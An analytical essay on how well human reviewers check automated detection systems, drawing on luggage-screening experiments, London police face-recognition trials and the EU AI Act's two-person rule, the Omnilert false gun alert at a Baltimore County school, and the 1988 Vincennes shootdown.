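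The time people have to search can matter as much as their skill. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to search each bag through a small movable window. The aid was right 85% of the time, with a sensitivity of 2.59. Participants with 10 seconds had an average sensitivity of 2.81, so they had little reason to defer to the aid. Those with 5 seconds averaged only 1.96 and could have gained a lot by relying on it, but Rieger and colleagues found no sign that they did. Across both groups, accuracy was slightly lower with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

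People with the aid also stopped searching sooner when a bag held no weapon. That saves time, but it makes their judgement a less independent check on the machine's.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, by contrast, hurried participants relied more on the software, which made them more accurate. The average participant still did worse than the software alone, because people overturned some of its correct answers and failed to catch its rare mistakes. An aid tends to help people most when they are inexperienced, hurried or facing a hard case, which is also when they are most likely to make the machine's results worse.

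### How much of the decision is the person's?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to the outcome. It asks how uncertain the final decision remains once we know the machine's answer. If the machine's answer always predicts the decision, the person has contributed nothing. With *X* for the final decision and *Y* for the machine's answer, the person's share is:

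$$\text{share} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)} \qquad\qquad H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, shown here for a decision that is "yes" with probability *p*. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty left once the machine's answer is known.

Suppose that a good detector flags 10% of bags, and a reviewer confirms 99% of the alarms and never flags anything else. The airport then searches 9.9% of all bags, so *H*(*X*), the uncertainty about whether a bag is searched, is 0.466 bits. Once we know the machine's answer, we can be certain that an unflagged bag won't be searched. For a flagged bag, 0.081 bits of uncertainty remain, and since a tenth of bags are flagged, the average over all bags is 0.0081 bits. The reviewer's share is 0.0081/0.466, or about 1.7%, even though the reviewer formally decides every alarm.

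This measures influence, not usefulness, so a reviewer who tossed a coin over each alarm would still have a share of about 35%. The measure also does not account for the stakes, so an operator who approved thousands of correct launches and stopped one missile aimed at an airliner would score almost zero.

Douer and Meyer tested the measure with 60 students in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). The students used a rectangle's length and a red or green light from an automated classifier to judge whether a factory item was defective. The researchers set the difficulty by choosing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped.

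| Person's d′ | Machine's d′ | Person's share, ideally | Person's share, actually | Best possible d′ together | Actual d′ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The pair clearly beat both members only when both were good. The third row doesn't show that the weak machine did any harm, because the figures for the person alone are upper limits set by the rectangles, and real students probably did a little worse. Students with the hard task and the good machine should have had 12% of the influence over the decision, but they took 46% and did worse than the machine alone. A rule that requires a reviewer to have a substantial influence could therefore make detection worse.

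### Reasons other than accuracy

Many people would keep a human reviewer even if the machine were more accurate alone, partly because they think someone should answer for a search, an arrest or a missile strike. Detection experiments can't settle whether they are right. But people who hold the reviewer responsible usually assume that the reviewer could have changed the outcome, and researchers can test this by planting wrong answers and counting how many the reviewer stops. The reviewer with a 1.7% share risks becoming what Douer and Meyer, using an existing term, call a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails.

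People may also cope better than the machine with cases unlike anything it was trained on, which the sleep study gives as a reason to keep them involved. This is plausible, but people also struggle with what they haven't seen before, as Sterchi and colleagues' screeners did. An airport could test the idea by trying items that are new to the machine on the machine alone, the screeners alone and the two together, and reporting the results separately from those for ordinary items.

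Deliberate deception seems to me the strongest of these reasons for airports, since a smuggler can look for whatever the software misses.

Suppose the machine normally finds 90% of threats and the person 80%, but a new way of packing weapons cuts the machine's hit rate to 10% and leaves the person's unchanged. If the person looks at every bag, following the machine half the time and their own judgment otherwise, the pair's hit rate falls from 90% to 85% on ordinary threats but rises from 10% to 45% on the disguised ones. Leaving false alarms aside, adding the person raises the overall hit rate if more than one in eight threats are packed this way, and others may quickly copy a method that works.

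Airports can also test this by paying people to try to evade the software and recording whether screeners catch what it misses. The benefit would disappear under alarm-only screening, in which screeners check only what the software flags.

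## Does requiring two people to confirm a match help?

Police who use live face recognition already work much as airport staff would under alarm-only screening. Software compares every passing face with a watchlist, and officers examine only the people it flags, so they can reject a bad match but can't catch a wanted person the software missed. EU law will require two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but allows exemptions for the police. Much of the evidence on such checks comes from London, where the EU rule doesn't apply.

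### From a face to a stop

The software turns a face into numbers that describe its features, then compares them with the numbers for each photograph on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alert. *Live facial recognition*, the College of Policing's guidance for British forces, says that trained staff then review the alert and decide whether to act.

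The chance that a match with a score of 0.64 is correct depends partly on how many people from the watchlist are in the crowd, so the score doesn't mean a 64% chance. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), from Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology, describes an extreme case in which British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false. London's main force, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), had 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, and at that rate we would expect about one from the stations. The software may have been no worse at rejecting innocent faces there, but it found nobody on the watchlist, so its only alert was wrong.

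The reviewing officer sees the camera image beside the watchlist photograph and accepts or rejects the match. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe the standard as the "balance of probability", meaning the match is more likely right than wrong. If the officer accepts it, colleagues on the street stop the person and ask for proof of identity, usually a document. They can also use a mobile fingerprint scanner.

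### What the EU rule says

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively, with safeguards that suit the risks. Under the European Commission's text, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A company could meet that duty with a warning and some training, because Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers catch the system's mistakes.

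Paragraph 5 contains the two-person rule for remote biometric identification (identifying people from a distance without their active involvement). The organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The Act doesn't define "separately". Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and to include the person operating the system. So one of the two could be the operator who first received the alert and told a colleague about it.

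The exemption for policing, migration, border control and asylum isn't automatic, because EU or national law must first treat the rule as disproportionate, but it could remove the second reviewer in the settings where a wrong match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. (A separate part of the Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a short list of purposes.)

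As of December 2026, the two-person rule has not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### How officers checked matches in the London trials

Fussey and Murray watched six of the Met's trial deployments between June 2018 and February 2019. The software produced 42 matches that they could analyse. Officers rejected 16 matches and tried to stop the people in the other 26, but lost four in the crowd. The software had correctly identified eight of the 22 people they stopped and misidentified the other 14.

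The officers' behaviour changed partway through, as a count from the published alert records shows.

| | Matches | Rejected by officers | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, right person | Stopped, wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before officers first rejected a match | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| From the first rejection onwards | 35 | 16 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

The officers accepted every match for more than two full deployments. This may be partly because their briefings stressed human judgement but also called the technology "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Later the officers became more confident about rejecting matches. Two of the rejected matches paired people of different genders and one paired people of different ethnicities, mistakes a person can see at a glance.

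If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the officers caught 16 of the 30 wrong matches whose outcome we know. The true figure may be lower, since nobody checked the identities of the people they let pass. At least half of the stops should also have been correct under the standard of "more likely right than wrong", but only 36% were.

A stricter threshold might have helped more than the reviewers did. The records give similarity scores for 37 of the 42 matches, all from the last four deployments. Among these, every wrong stop scored 0.60 or less, while six of the eight right ones scored at least 0.61. If the Met had set the threshold at 0.61 instead of 0.55, the software would have produced seven alerts, six of them right and one that officers rejected. The Met would also have missed three arrests, two of people on the watchlist and one of a person whom the software had misidentified but who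 was wanted for something else. It is easy to find a good threshold for so few cases once the results are known, so this one would probably work less well on a new crowd.

### When two officers disagreed

The trials had no two-person rule, but several officers often looked at the same match. When they disagreed, the practice in the final deployment was to stop the person. One officer's confirmation was therefore enough, whereas the EU requires both reviewers to confirm the match.

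The final deployment also gave street officers handheld devices that received each alert at the same time as the control room. The street officers decided to stop someone on five occasions and were right twice. According to Fussey and Murray, the control room had rejected all three wrong matches and one of the correct ones, and was still discussing the other correct one.

In an earlier deployment in Soho, one officer decided a match was probably wrong because the two faces seemed to differ in age. A colleague had already left the van and stopped the person, who turned out to be the day's only confirmed wanted person.

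If the Met had required both sets of officers to agree, it would have avoided three wrongful stops and lost two or three arrests. Requiring agreement usually means missing some correct matches, and these cases are too few to show whether the trade-off would normally be better or worse than this.

The EU rule can help only if the second person sometimes rejects a match that the first has accepted. When the control room decided to stop someone, street officers with handheld devices never rejected the match, although four of the control room's decisions to stop people in Romford were wrong. The officers may have thought the decision had already been made, or they may have seen the same resemblance in the same pictures.

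### What a second reviewer would add now

London's alerts are now right far more often. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 2,435 alerts between 6 January and 7 September, of which the force classes 13 as confirmed false. About 1,270 arrests followed. The force classes about 40 alerts as true but unconfirmed, and none as false but unconfirmed. Even if all the unconfirmed alerts were wrong, about 98% of the total would have been right.

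The Metropolitan Police's low number of false alerts mainly reflects the software, its threshold and who was in the crowd, rather than the officers who review matches. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025) reports that deployments led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The software wrongly flagged 10 people that year, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. All 10 count as false alerts, although officers spoke only briefly to six of them and didn't stop the other four.

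A very accurate system also leaves a second reviewer fewer errors to catch. Suppose a second reviewer rejects 80% of wrong matches and, by mistake, 10% of right ones. Among the 22 people stopped in the trials, that reviewer would prevent about 11 wrongful stops and lose about one correct match. Among the 2,435 alerts from 2026, the same reviewer would prevent about 10 wrongful stops and lose about 240 correct matches. A second review is easier to justify when a wrong match can lead to a night in a cell rather than a brief conversation, and harder to justify when a lost match could mean missing a rapist rather than a shoplifter.

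Reviewers may also stop looking carefully when nearly every match is right. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* calls this an accuracy-trust paradox, in which a system becomes harder to supervise as it becomes more capable. The 2026 record covers roughly 250 deployments with about ten alerts each, and a reviewer who attended all of them would have seen a confirmed false match about once every 19 deployments. No published test shows how often London's reviewers would catch a false match.

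### The same face, the same photograph

In February 2024, London officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge after the software matched him to a photograph of his brother. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the officers questioned him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The South East Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents.

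A second officer comparing the photographs might well have confirmed that match, because brothers look alike. Thompson's identity documents were much better evidence, because resembling his brother could not change the name on them. Thompson and a campaigner later challenged the Met's policy in court and lost. The case concerned how much freedom the policy gave officers to choose where to use the technology and whom to look for, so the judges didn't assess how well officers check matches.

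Police wrongly stopped Thompson but did not arrest him. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) mentions a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match, but gives no details. The American case of Robert Williams is better documented. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2020 that a Michigan state police examiner ran a search using a still from a shop's security footage, and the results included Williams's driving-licence photograph. Detroit police put that photograph in a line-up, which they showed to a security contractor who had seen the footage but not the theft. She picked Williams, and the police arrested him and held him for about 30 hours.

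The two people who appeared to confirm the match had both compared the same photograph with the same poor footage, and the contractor saw Williams's face only because the software had suggested it. Software that searches a large database is very good at finding innocent people who resemble a suspect, and a witness may then pick one of them because of that resemblance. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition match or a line-up that directly follows one.

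Two reviewers can both be wrong about whether a person is still wanted, as well as about whether the face matches. In one London trial, the software and the officers correctly recognised a man from the watchlist, but the courts had already dealt with his case and the police no longer wanted him. Any number of people could have confirmed that match without noticing the problem unless they also checked the police record, and Article 14 only requires them to verify the identification.

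Two reviewers may also be more likely to make the same mistake with faces from some groups. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the Met's 10 false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds, and that the force called the imbalance statistically insignificant. Whether it was depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past the cameras. If half were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of 10 about one time in 18, but if a third were, it would do so about one time in 300. People are generally worse at telling apart unfamiliar faces from other ethnic groups, so two reviewers from the same background may both find it hard to reject a false match involving someone from another.

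### What "separately" would have to mean

Experiments suggest that a second reviewer shouldn't know the first one's answer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the same or different. The labels shifted people's threshold, so that a pair labelled "same" looked more like a match, without changing how well they told matches from non-matches. A human's label had as much influence as a computer's. A second officer who hears that a colleague has confirmed a match is therefore likely to apply a lower standard to it.

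In a related experiment, described in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated, and gave them advice that was wrong half of the time. Based on the published averages, people followed right advice on about 30 of 40 faces and wrong advice on about 17 of 40. In the earlier study that supplied the faces, people working without advice got about 72% of them right. Compared roughly with that figure, right advice raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 15. Again, whether the advice seemed to come from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

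Pearson and colleagues also describe a problem with fingerprint searches. Software ranks the possible matches, and examiners wrongly accept more of the candidates at the top of the list and wrongly reject more of those further down. If two reviewers see the same ranking, they may both favour the same candidate.

Independent judgements can help a lot. Phillips, Yates and colleagues tested forensic face examiners in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018) and found that averaging several people's separate ratings made them more accurate. But one examiner combined with the best algorithm did better than two examiners combined. An organisation with good software may gain more from one person who judges the faces without knowing the software's answer than from a second person who knows it.

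In the London trials, officers let through 14 of 30 known wrong matches. A second officer who let through the same share would reduce that to about seven if their errors were independent of the first officer's, but would catch none of the 14 if they made all the same mistakes.

To get close to the lower figure, each reviewer would have to record an answer before learning the other's, and neither should see the similarity score first. They would also need some matches known to be wrong mixed in with the real ones, because otherwise they would know that the software had matched every pair they saw. At least one of them should have something the software didn't use, such as a second photograph, the person's height or an up-to-date record. This is easier when police are searching old footage than when a person is about to disappear into a crowd. In the trials, officers short of time began looking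 for people while colleagues were still discussing the match, and every such case led to an attempted stop.

### A safeguard or an excuse?

The two-person rule is useful even when the second reviewer rarely disagrees, because it requires identifiable people to check each match. Article 12 of the AI Act requires these systems to keep a log that identifies the people who verified each result, so an investigator can later ask them what they saw. The Act doesn't clearly require the log to record each person's answer, but if it did, an organisation could find out how often reviewers disagree and which of them tends to be right.

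Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, makes the main argument against relying on rules like this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After surveying 41 policies, he concludes that people mostly cannot make the corrections the policies expect of them. The rules can then do harm by making a flawed system look safe and letting officials and vendors shift the blame to the reviewer. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they depend on it.

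The early London deployments fit Green's description, since officers had the authority to reject matches and accepted every one. The later deployments fit it less well, because officers rejected 16 matches and probably spared many people a stop. Removing those officers would have made the trials worse. Green's demand for evidence is still justified, because nobody could have known in advance whether the Met's officers would reject any matches or accept them all.

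Requiring a second person to confirm a match would do little to meet that demand. The Met's 2026 record lists the number of false alerts, arrests and faces scanned at each deployment, but not how many matches the reviewers rejected or how often those rejections were correct.

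## Why can a correct objection fail to stop the response?

A reviewer can correctly reject a machine's alarm and still not stop the response, because someone else may act on it. In the last of the London trials, officers on the street wrongly stopped three people whose matches the control room had rejected. This also happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Software that looks for guns in camera footage flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was holding a bag of chips. Officials cancelled the alert within two minutes, but armed police arrived 17 minutes later, then handcuffed and searched him.

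### From the camera to the police

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, makes the software, which runs on the school system's existing cameras. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that when the software detects something likely enough to be a weapon, the company's monitoring staff look at the images before passing anything to the schools. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety then validate or cancel each alert. If they validate it, the department calls the police. If they cancel it, nobody should do anything more. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness".

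This process has two rounds of alarm review. The company's staff and the district's staff must both accept an alert before the department calls the police, so either group can prevent the call.

Together, the company's and the district's reviews stop nearly all of the software's detections. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated the incident, found that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If the two figures cover the same alerts, fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's detections required a call.

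Allen and three friends sued in November 2026, alleging that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the Inspector General's figure doesn't quite support that, because some of the alerts that didn't require police were for replica weapons or objects worth a closer look.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

The school system has published a timeline of the evening.

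| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
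| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal had received the alert as a text message. According to The Baltimore Banner's coverage of the Inspector General's findings, the principal followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. Investigators concluded that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

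The students give a harsher account in their complaint, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the group representing them, summarises on its page *Omnilert*. They allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that the officer forwarded it to the police. This could be true even if the principal did try to reach safety staff, since nobody may have answered, or the principal may have tried only after the report.

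In Simpson (2026), *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, the students say eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, and ordered all four onto their knees before handcuffing and searching them. When the search found nothing, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another allegedly thanked the students for not running away, which he said "would have been a real problem". No court has ruled on these claims, but if the second officer did say this, he thought the stop could have ended much worse.

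### Who agreed with the machine?

At least five people or groups made a judgement that evening.

| Who | What they did | Agreed with the software? | Effect on the police response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | Forwarded the image because it resembled a gun | Yes | Let the alert reach the district |
| District safety staff and the police facilitator | Cancelled the alert | No | Closed the official route to the police |
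| The principal | Reported the alert | Yes, in effect | Opened a second route |
| The school resource officer | Called the precinct | Yes, in effect | Turned the report into a police call |
| Officers at the scene | Stopped and searched the students | Yes, until they found no gun | Carried out the response, then ended it |

The words "in effect" are needed because the principal may have believed the object was a gun or may only have wanted an officer to check. Either way, the precinct received a report of an armed person.

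Only the people who cancelled the alert overrode the software, and they were right. They had the authority to decide, while the principal was notified only for information. But their authority covered only the alert, and a principal who is worried about a gun can contact a police officer without permission. The written procedure required two groups of reviewers to agree before the police were called, but in practice the police came because one recipient believed the alert.

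The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If 5,000 alerts each reached a dozen people besides the reviewers, there would be 60,000 opportunities for someone to act on a cancelled alert. Even one mistake in 60,000, an excellent record for a busy group of people, would be enough to cause an incident like the one at Kenwood.

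The alarm also became more convincing as people passed it on. A report that comes from a school principal through a police officer sounds as if two people have confirmed it, but there is no sign that either had seen anything beyond the original footage. Detroit police made a similar mistake with Robert Williams, when an examiner and a witness both relied on the same poor video. The patrol officers who went to Kenwood were responding to a "suspicious person with a weapon", a description that gave them no reason to ask whether anyone had reviewed a camera alert.

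A number on the alert may have added to this. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) alleges that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun. Fewer than one in 100 forwarded alerts needed the police at all, so alerts with that score could be right nine times in ten only if they were very rare. The score was more likely a measure of how closely the object resembled a gun, like the similarity scores in face recognition. Someone who read it as the probability of a real gun would have had good reason to call for help.

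The police knew about the cancellation. Their facilitator had helped to make it, and ten people in the department were on the list for the alert. But according to the lawsuit, the officers who went to the school hadn't seen the cancellation.

### Did the system work as intended?

Omnilert and the school system both said that the technology had worked as intended. In a news report reposted by FOP Lodge 4, a police union, a company spokesman said the monitoring team had verified the image because it "closely resembled a gun being held". The company blamed the way the bag was lit and other problems with the image, and declined to release it. Allen, who says police showed him the image, told The Baltimore Banner, "It looked like a bag of chips." The Inspector General said instead that the software had responded to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand rather than to the bag alone.

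The company's defence of the first few minutes is reasonable. Its monitoring staff passed on an image they thought resembled a gun, and the district's staff corrected the mistake quickly.

The notifications are part of the product, and their design made the alarm far more noticeable than its cancellation. The alarm came with a video and an enlarged image, while the correction was a line of text. Investigators found that someone studying the picture on a phone could easily overlook the message withdrawing the alarm.

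WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the Inspector General found no evidence of racial bias in the software. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes it is biased and asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The software analyses objects and doesn't take race into account, but it could still make more mistakes with some groups. Someone would have to compare false-alarm rates between groups to find out. Davis's question is about the principal's decision, so a finding about the software can't answer it.

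### Getting a cancellation to hold

The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. It also recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, so that everyone sees the same format, and that school executives and police have training twice a year. Investigators were told that administrators had been trained before the system went live, but they couldn't confirm this because nobody produced attendance records. The investigators also warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

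The district accepted the recommendations. It retrained all administrators in November 2025, and the police reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. Administrators with a concern about an alert must now contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools.

That last change comes closest to solving the main problem, because it puts the decision in one place for everyone. A principal who doubts a cancellation, or hasn't seen one, can ask the people who reviewed the image. But the principal at Kenwood said they had tried to reach safety staff, so the rule will only work if someone answers the phone at 7:15 in the evening. It also relies on people remembering a procedure they seldom use. Thousands of alerts over two years, divided among 165 schools, come to perhaps a few dozen per school, and hardly any involve a real gun.

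**The cancellation also has to reach everyone who saw the alarm or heard about it second-hand.** Using a single app would help the people on the alert list, but not a dispatcher who gets a phone call. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert. The group is suing the district, so it has an interest in showing that better procedures were available. Still, a status check would probably have stopped the Kenwood response if the caller mentioned Omnilert. Sending each alert to fewer people would also help, because fewer people could pass it on.

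Finally, **nobody should act on an alert that the reviewers haven't validated**. If the police respond unless they are told to stop, they will still respond when they miss a cancellation. If they instead need confirmation from the reviewers, a lost message delays the response. At Kenwood, that delay would have been about two minutes.

Two minutes is a long time if the gun is real, so the rule shouldn't apply to someone who sees a gun with their own eyes. That person ought to call the police at once. A principal looking at a student through a window has evidence that the reviewers lack, unlike one looking at the reviewers' picture on a smaller screen.

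Reviewers can also cancel a real threat. Suppose one forwarded alert in 200 shows a real gun, and reviewers wrongly cancel a tenth of those. About one cancelled alert in 2,000 would then be real. This risk is a good reason to let a principal challenge a cancellation, and the lawyers' group suggests requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides one. But the risk is too small to justify sending armed officers without asking, because they would confront students over about 2,000 cancelled alerts for each gun they found.

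A few weeks after Kenwood, police responded to an Omnilert alert at another school in the county, Parkville High. AI Incident Database's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) reproduces a news report that officers arrived at around 5 pm on a Friday and searched the school while students were moved elsewhere. They found no weapon, as WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* also reports. This false alarm isn't enough to judge the district's changes, which were meant to stop people acting on cancelled alerts. Police may also respond to a false alarm because reviewers validated it by mistake, or were unsure and wanted someone to look. Moving students while officers search a building is a much milder response to a doubtful alert than pointing guns at the person in the picture.

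### Guns found and guns missed

Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, gives an example in favor of detection systems, a district whose system identified six real firearms. Finding those guns could justify a great many false alarms, but how many depends on what the students intended to do with the guns, whether staff would have found them anyway, and how many other guns the system missed. In Baltimore County, officials showed Councilman Julian Jones cases in which, he said, Omnilert had supplied information that "helped prevent bad outcomes", but his statement included no numbers.

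Reviewing alerts takes comparatively little staff time. If three people spend two minutes on each alert, as they did at Kenwood, a thousand alerts take about 100 hours. The district's contract with Omnilert costs $2.6 million over three years. Parker and Pryce report in *The Baltimore Sun* that the neighbouring city of Baltimore agreed to pay $5.5 million for a system from another company, Evolv, and that leaders in both places proposed reviews after the Kenwood incident. Money spent on detectors isn't available for other safety work, but the most serious harm at Kenwood came from the armed response.

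Making sure that people respect a cancellation would prevent most of that harm. Unlike raising the threshold, it would lead to almost no extra missed guns, as long as the reviewers rarely cancel a real threat.

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off an AI weapons detector that kept confusing weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school was helping to test the detector, Wi-AI, which looks for hidden weapons by measuring how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals. The developer said that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment, so the result may not apply to finished products.

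The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which would have let it use Wi-AI as its main security system, but the superintendent said the detector was nowhere near that. Even 95% might have been too low. If it meant wrongly flagging 5% of harmless students, a school with 1,000 students would have about 50 false alarms every morning. That many would be hard to manage under any system of reviewers and cancellations, so it was more useful for staff to be able to reject the whole detector than only individual alarms.

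Reviewers can't act on a gun that the software never flags. In January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing one student and wounding others. The school was running Omnilert, but it issued no alert before the shooting began. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) reports that the company said the gunman wasn't close enough to the cameras. A survivor is suing Omnilert, alleging among other things that it failed to warn schools about such limits. The survivor is also suing the firm that installed the system, over its placement of the cameras. These claims are also unproven.

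## What happened when air-defence crews accepted or rejected the machine's identification?

The reviewers at Kenwood took about two minutes to cancel a false alert. An air-defence crew may have less time to decide whether a radar track is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft, and a mistake either way can kill people. In 1988, the crew of an American warship shot down an airliner after coming to believe the opposite of what their instruments showed. In 2003, American Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, one that the system had misidentified and one that was flying near a false missile track. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly rejected a computer's warning of a nuclear attack.

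All of these systems followed rules that engineers had written in advance, whereas modern AI learns from examples, so we can't infer from these cases how often today's software makes mistakes. But the crews had much the same job as someone who reviews a modern system's alarms.

Several of the decisions depended on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship or battery sends a signal to an aircraft and the aircraft's equipment replies with a code. Some modes, or kinds of code, are for military aircraft, but any aircraft can send Mode III, which airliners use.

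### What the crew of the Vincennes could see

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board.

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays the results to the crew. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sending only a Mode III code, but the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

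Aegis measured the aircraft's position, speed and altitude and recorded its IFF code, but it did not classify the type of aircraft, and the radar operators couldn't tell a large one from a small one. People added the labels, with one operator marking the track "unknown-assumed enemy" and another later tagging it as an F-14. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the aircraft experiment with cadets, write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this, but the inquiry doesn't support that account.

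The crew therefore overrode the machine's data rather than its identification. This case most closely matches the row of the agreement table in which the machine gives no alert for something harmless and a person raises a false alarm.

The F-14 label came from a separate IFF readout, which showed replies from wherever the operator had pointed it. The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas but, according to the inquiry, left the readout pointing at the airport for almost 90 seconds. It then showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Atmospheric conditions let signals travel unusually far, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. A colleague interrogated the airliner again and got only Mode III, but several people had already heard the F-14 report, and the label stayed. The crew had accepted a reading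 that belonged to a different aircraft, and they interpreted everything else in light of it.

The belief that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began calling out that it was losing altitude, although his own console would have shown it rising. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The inquiry also thought he might have mixed up altitude and range, or called out the range and been misheard.

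The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. His air-threat adviser had the correct altitude on his own console but passed on the petty officer's report without checking it.

Two people came closer to the truth. An officer on Vincennes saw the aircraft slowly rising, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. About 18 miles away, the captain of USS Sides judged the aircraft to be no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and nobody had detected a fighter's radar signals. The last two reasons also applied to Vincennes. The published timeline, which has many deletions, records no message from Sides telling Vincennes of its captain's judgment.

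Senior officers disagreed about whether the correct data would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the aircraft would still have been unidentified, heading for the ship from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. He added that it could have attacked even at its true altitude.

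A correct altitude could not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner, but it may still have mattered, because hearing that the aircraft was climbing would have given the captain another reason to wait. He had already held fire once, at 20 miles, because his ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. He had little time to think, since he made his decision about 3 minutes 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, and the gunboats took up most of his attention during that time.

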